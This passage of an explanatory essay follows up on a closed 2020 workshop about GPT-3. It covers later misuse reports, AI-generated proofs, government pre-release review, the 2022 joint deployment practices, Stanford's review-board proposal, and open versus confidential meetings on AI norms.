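OpenAI's later reports include many cases of both profit-seeking and state-backed misuse. The ten cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) include comment spam apparently from the Philippines, deceptive job applications, influence operations and a likely "task scam" from Cambodia. Task scams lure people with offers of easy paid work online. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes romance scams and "pig butchering", in which a fraudster builds a victim's trust before proposing a fake investment. The fraudsters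 used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* lists fake legal services and a state-linked harassment campaign among the other cases.

So the workshop's question offered a choice between two threats that both materialized, and it left out a third, fraud aimed at individuals. The reports can't show which is most common, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), another account of its February findings, that the people it catches may use several AI models at different stages of their work.

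### Did scale lead to reasoning?

The participants also asked whether abilities like symbolic manipulation would come from scaling or need other techniques. AI systems have since gone far beyond anything the participants are on record as predicting in that area. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later, it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof contained a completely new construction.

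These results seem to have come from both scale and new methods, which the participants' question had treated as alternatives. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), whereas GPT-3 only continued the text a user gave it. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems in steps, and have given them tools such as proof checkers that expose mistakes. Scale surely helped, since each of these methods works better with a more capable model.

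Another of the workshop's questions was whether a better understanding of scaling could make it more efficient, and later work showed that it could. In 2022, DeepMind published new scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Rethink Priorities estimates that a developer following these laws could match GPT-3 with about a third of the computing power. The prediction that models would increasingly handle more than text has also come true. The propagandists of June 2026, for example, were asking ChatGPT for cartoons as well as comments.

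The dispute over understanding remains open, but it is now harder to argue that language models can only exploit superficial patterns, because they produce new proofs that pass line-by-line checking. The proofs provide little evidence about whether a model has intentions or whether its words refer to anything outside language, so participants who made those the test of understanding could accept every result of 2026 without changing their minds.

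### Who gets access, and who decides what is safe?

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, and with GPT-3 it admitted users in stages instead. It began with a private trial, tested riskier uses with a few customers, and limited how much text each customer could generate. According to Musser, it dropped the waiting list about eighteen months after announcing GPT-3. It did the same for the image generator DALL·E 2 after only five months.

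Workshop participants had also asked what tests would show that a model was safe for a particular use. OpenAI reported in 2022 that existing academic tests often missed the risks it saw in practice. For example, some measured only one kind of bias, and others used multiple-choice questions to assess a system used mainly to write text. The company built its own tests for toxic text and trained software to detect content that broke its rules. These tools helped OpenAI run its service, but it was still judging its own product.

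In 2026 the US government took a larger part in decisions about releasing models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

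Early access gives officials a chance to find problems while a developer can still fix them, a chance the workshop participants could not count on in 2020. The standard a model must meet to pass is much less clear. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the government would not disclose details. Outsiders are left wondering how the government judges models, much as they wondered in 2020 how OpenAI chose its users.

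Lawmakers have taken up the suggestion that people should have to disclose AI-generated text. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires this for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. In American politics, however, Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) that more than 70% of 220 campaign videos made partly or wholly with AI carried no disclosure.

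The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). But Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

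## Can closed workshops shape research norms?

A closed workshop might shape research norms in five steps:

1. People speak candidly, because nobody outside will learn who said what.
2. They settle on a list of problems that need work.
3. Someone publishes a summary, so that people who weren't there can use the list.
4. Researchers study the problems, or companies issue a joint statement about how to handle them.
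5. Other developers adopt the recommended practices.

The evidence that the October 2020 workshop went through these steps is uneven. The first step is hard to test because nobody knows what the same people would have said under their own names. The ten research questions are a list of problems, but outsiders can't tell whether the participants chose them together or the four authors wrote them afterwards. The summary itself shows that the third step happened. Musser's cost analysis, which quotes the participants' disagreement, is the clearest example of follow-up research.

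Adoption is the hardest step to show. The ideal test would compare developers whose staff attended with those whose staff did not, but the Chatham House Rule keeps the guest list private. Companies can still credit the published summary, so documents are the best place to look for influence.

### The joint recommendations of June 2022

The most likely candidate for a resulting norm came nearly twenty months after the workshop. OpenAI and two other companies that sold access to language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued a joint statement, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It has three parts:

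- To prohibit misuse, developers should publish rules against harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. They should enforce the rules, for example by filtering content, monitoring for unusual activity and approving applications before launch.
- To mitigate unintentional harm, they should evaluate models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training data and use techniques such as learning from human feedback. They should also document the weaknesses that remain, such as a tendency to write insecure code.
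- To collaborate with stakeholders, they should build diverse teams, seek broad input and publish what they learn about misuse. They should also treat workers well, for instance by letting people who label data opt out of a task.

Much of this resembles what participants discussed at the October workshop, including filters, human feedback and tests for bias. They had also widely agreed that leading developers should set norms responsibly. But the three companies attributed their principles to their own experience of providing models through an API. OpenAI had also had similar rules against misuse since it launched its API four months before the workshop, so that part of the statement probably comes more from those rules than from the workshop.

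The statement does not mention the workshop, and the closest thing to a documented link is indirect. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), endorsed the recommendations and referred to a blog post about release norms that he had recently co-written. In that post, he and his co-writers thank all four people who wrote the workshop summary for their feedback. The people who wrote up the workshop were therefore still discussing norms with Stanford researchers in 2022, but this connects them to someone who endorsed the recommendations, not to the companies that wrote them. Brundage might have carried ideas from the workshop into OpenAI's policies, though no known document shows it.

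GPT-3 itself could also explain the resemblance. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Liang said that CRFM grew out of the rise of models like GPT-3, which were "all driven by industry", and a feeling at HAI that universities should respond. Anyone who had used GPT-3 and worried about spam could have written a similar list of precautions without hearing about the workshop.

The supporters were Liang, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and John Bansemer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). All five praised or welcomed the effort, but none promised to follow the recommendations. Google called the recommendations a step taken by "these AI providers", which suggests it didn't count itself among those providers. Meta and EleutherAI, which favoured releasing weights more openly, were not among the supporters.

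The three companies' principles also came late by the workshop's own reasoning. Participants had wanted the leaders to set norms within six to nine months. By June 2022 that period had long passed, and Meta had released a close copy of GPT-3 the month before. The companies hoped their principles would be useful whatever a developer's release strategy, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't approve applications or monitor use.

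### Stanford's proposal for a review board

Liang gave his endorsement but wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help develop the norms, because the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result. By this standard, three companies can write sensible rules but lack the authority to set them for everyone else.

The blog post he referred to, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, May 2022), proposed a process for deciding how to release foundation models, its term for models that people can adapt to many tasks. It argued that developers should not each decide alone, because one careless release could harm everybody and developers working separately would waste effort rediscovering the same problems. The post covers access for outside researchers, not commercial products.

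It proposed a review board, which would work like this:

1. A developer describes a model and the research it most wants to see.
2. A researcher submits a short proposal giving the aims of the project, the kind of access it needs and a plan for managing its risks.
3. At least three board members review the proposal, including one from the developer.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it, and the developer makes the final decision.
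5. If the developer approves, the researcher gets access.

A researcher might, for example, ask for a model's weights and agree after negotiation to use an API instead. Norms would build up from many such decisions, as case law does. This process answers the workshop's question about how to allocate access more directly than the joint recommendations do.

The board's weakness is that a developer could overrule it or decline to take part. Its only power would be publicity, since everyone could see when a developer had rejected its advice. Liang and colleagues also wanted transparency by default, with confidentiality allowed for compelling reasons. The Chatham House Rule instead keeps participants' names confidential by default.

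### Does candour require secrecy?

In August 2021, Stanford's CRFM held a two-day open workshop that partially tested the case for anonymity. The public invitation, Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Foundation Models* (2021), included an option to attend online, and the hosts later posted recordings. The topics overlapped with those of the October 2020 workshop and included norms for releasing models.

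The lack of anonymity did not prevent harsh criticism. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the name the hosts had just given their centre. He told the workshop that the models were "castles in the air" with "no foundations whatsoever", according to Stanford CRFM's *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021).

The hosts then published a longer version of the criticism, *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021). Malik accepted that language models were useful, but argued that intelligence also depends on perceiving and acting in the physical world, so universities should keep exploring other approaches. Readers could see that Malik had worked in AI for over forty years and led a group that had been early to pre-train vision models on general data. Under the Chatham House Rule, they would have known Malik only as "one participant".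 In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) called open discourse "necessary for forging the right norms".

But Malik was an established professor criticizing another university's choice of words. An employee criticizing an employer's product risks much more. Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on large language models, according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, though Google described her departure as a resignation. She left in December 2020, less than two months after the closed workshop. Chan (2026) reported in *The king and AI* that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with human life, but he did so while resigning. Two cases can't show how often employees keep quiet, but they make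 the fear of speaking out understandable.

Some academics may need anonymity too. A researcher waiting for access to GPT-3 in the autumn of 2020 had a reason not to annoy OpenAI in public. Anonymity matters most to people who depend on the company under discussion for a salary or for access to its models.

All this is a good reason to hide who made a remark, but a weaker reason to hide who attended, because a guest list doesn't reveal what anyone said.

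### Other objections to closed meetings

Outsiders can't check anonymous claims, and this matters more for some claims than for others. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who made it, and Musser studied the dispute about the cost of propaganda without any names. But to judge an estimate based on experience, such as the forecast of how long the lead would last, readers need to know whether the speaker had ever trained a large model.

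Critics also object that organizers choose which views are represented when they choose whom to invite. Every meeting has this problem to some extent, even one open to the public. Critics of Stanford's open workshop told Tech Brew that its framing took the benefits and spread of language models for granted. Emily Bender, the lead author of *Stochastic Parrots*, asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute thought that the new name, "foundation models", separated the technology from earlier criticism of it. Liang replied that a foundation is only part of a house, and that these were "shaky foundations". Because the workshop was open, outsiders could see and challenge its framing immediately. After the closed workshop, they had to wait for a summary, and they still can't tell whose views were missing.

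A better reply to the complaint that OpenAI employees helped write the summary is that they knew more than anyone else about GPT-3 and its users. Liang and colleagues faced the same choice in designing their board. They thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any developers could become "untethered to reality", so they recommended a balance. The workshop summary had a balance of sorts, with two authors each from OpenAI and Stanford, but both institutions had helped bring about the workshop, so none of the authors was fully independent.

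The absence of affected people is harder to excuse. The fields that Tamkin and colleagues list are mostly academic, and nothing in their summary indicates that content moderators, say, or members of religious groups that GPT-3 stereotyped attended as representatives. Organizers can reasonably defend a small meeting of experts as a first stage if wider consultation follows, but the first meeting often determines which questions get asked later. A trade unionist, for example, would probably have insisted that the workshop's ten questions include one about jobs.

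Finally, a workshop can't bind anyone who wasn't there. This objection applies equally to open meetings, since a norm has no legal force and can't bind attendees either. Defenders of the workshop could answer that only a few companies could build a model like GPT-3, so a norm among them would cover most of the use of such models. That was a good answer in 2020, but it is less convincing now that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

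### Three designs compared

Two later workshops kept their discussions private but disclosed more than the 2020 workshop did. In October 2021, OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET gathered 30 experts for two days to discuss how language models might affect influence operations. The organizers sent participants a white paper in advance and spent months on further research after the workshop. This work resulted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023).

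The report names 23 participants without attributing particular views to them. They include Bansemer, who later endorsed the joint recommendations, and Brundage. Readers can also see from the list that the organizers invited at least one person who had publicly doubted the threat, EleutherAI's Connor Leahy. Many participants commented on a draft, but Goldstein and colleagues state that the report does not represent a consensus.

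In November 2024, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening in San Francisco, where more than 45 people discussed the safety of open AI models. Twelve participants had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) lists contributors as co-authors, including employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and the French AI company Mistral.

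| Workshop | Participants named? | Paper prepared beforehand? | Consensus claimed? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020, on GPT-3 | No | Not known | On some points | Summary with ten research questions |
| October 2021, on influence operations | Yes, 23 listed | Yes, circulated to participants | No, explicitly disclaimed | Report on threats and possible remedies |
| November 2024, on openness and safety | Yes, contributors credited as co-authors | Yes, 40 pages | Joint findings, with no vote reported | Research agenda and surveys of safety tools |

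Naming people does not remove the bias in who gets invited. The Columbia group concluded that openness can make AI safer, which was already Mozilla's position. In 2023 Mozilla and Columbia coordinated an open letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison". The names and the letter are public, so readers can take them into account. François and colleagues also write that their recommendations "informed" a French government summit in February 2025. That is the organizers' own account, and "informed" could mean anything from changing a policy to being read by officials.

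The 2021 design looks the best of the three for discussing norms. It protects individual remarks, reveals who attended and doesn't present a discussion as an agreement. But the report took fifteen months to appear, compared with sixteen weeks for the 2020 summary. That delay would defeat the purpose of a workshop that hoped to set norms before other developers caught up.

### Private talks in 2026

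The most prominent recent example is King Charles III's meeting with AI leaders, which began on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* put the planned guest list at around 30 industry figures. The meeting was private, but the palace released parts of the king's speech in advance, and the press named several guests, including Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer.

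The drafting that followed was less public. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, published ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the text developed through "further confidential discussions". The king acknowledged some disagreement during the drafting, but the headline principles don't show what it was about. Tamkin and colleagues had done the reverse in 2021, reporting the disagreements and leaving out the names.

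Reports differ on whether companies signed anything. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". But *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories. Faisal is probably right, because the Ditchley Foundation, which is in a position to know, mentions only "participants" from the companies.

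Either way, the companies don't have to do anything. The foundation did not intend the principles as regulation, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that they carry no penalties and that nobody checks compliance. Some are too vague to break, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". The guidance beneath them is more specific and includes a right to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and journalists could hold companies to such commitments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens, which is close to Liang's point about legitimacy.

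A standards body could go further by testing whether companies keep their promises. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the three companies had been discussing one privately. The talks began before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Amodei also wrote that the industry might need to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that slowing progress would be "well worth the cost", as Chan reported.

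On 18 September, the day after the Dumfries House meeting, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). American antitrust law generally lets a company slow its own work but restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. The lawsuit doesn't prove that any such agreement exists, but companies that meet in private have no public record to show that they discussed only safety. Their lawyers may also tell staff to say less, which would undermine the candour that closed meetings are meant to encourage.

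Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). The October 2020 workshop carried little antitrust risk because OpenAI is the only AI developer known to have taken part. For the same reason, it could not have produced an agreement between developers about how to release their models.
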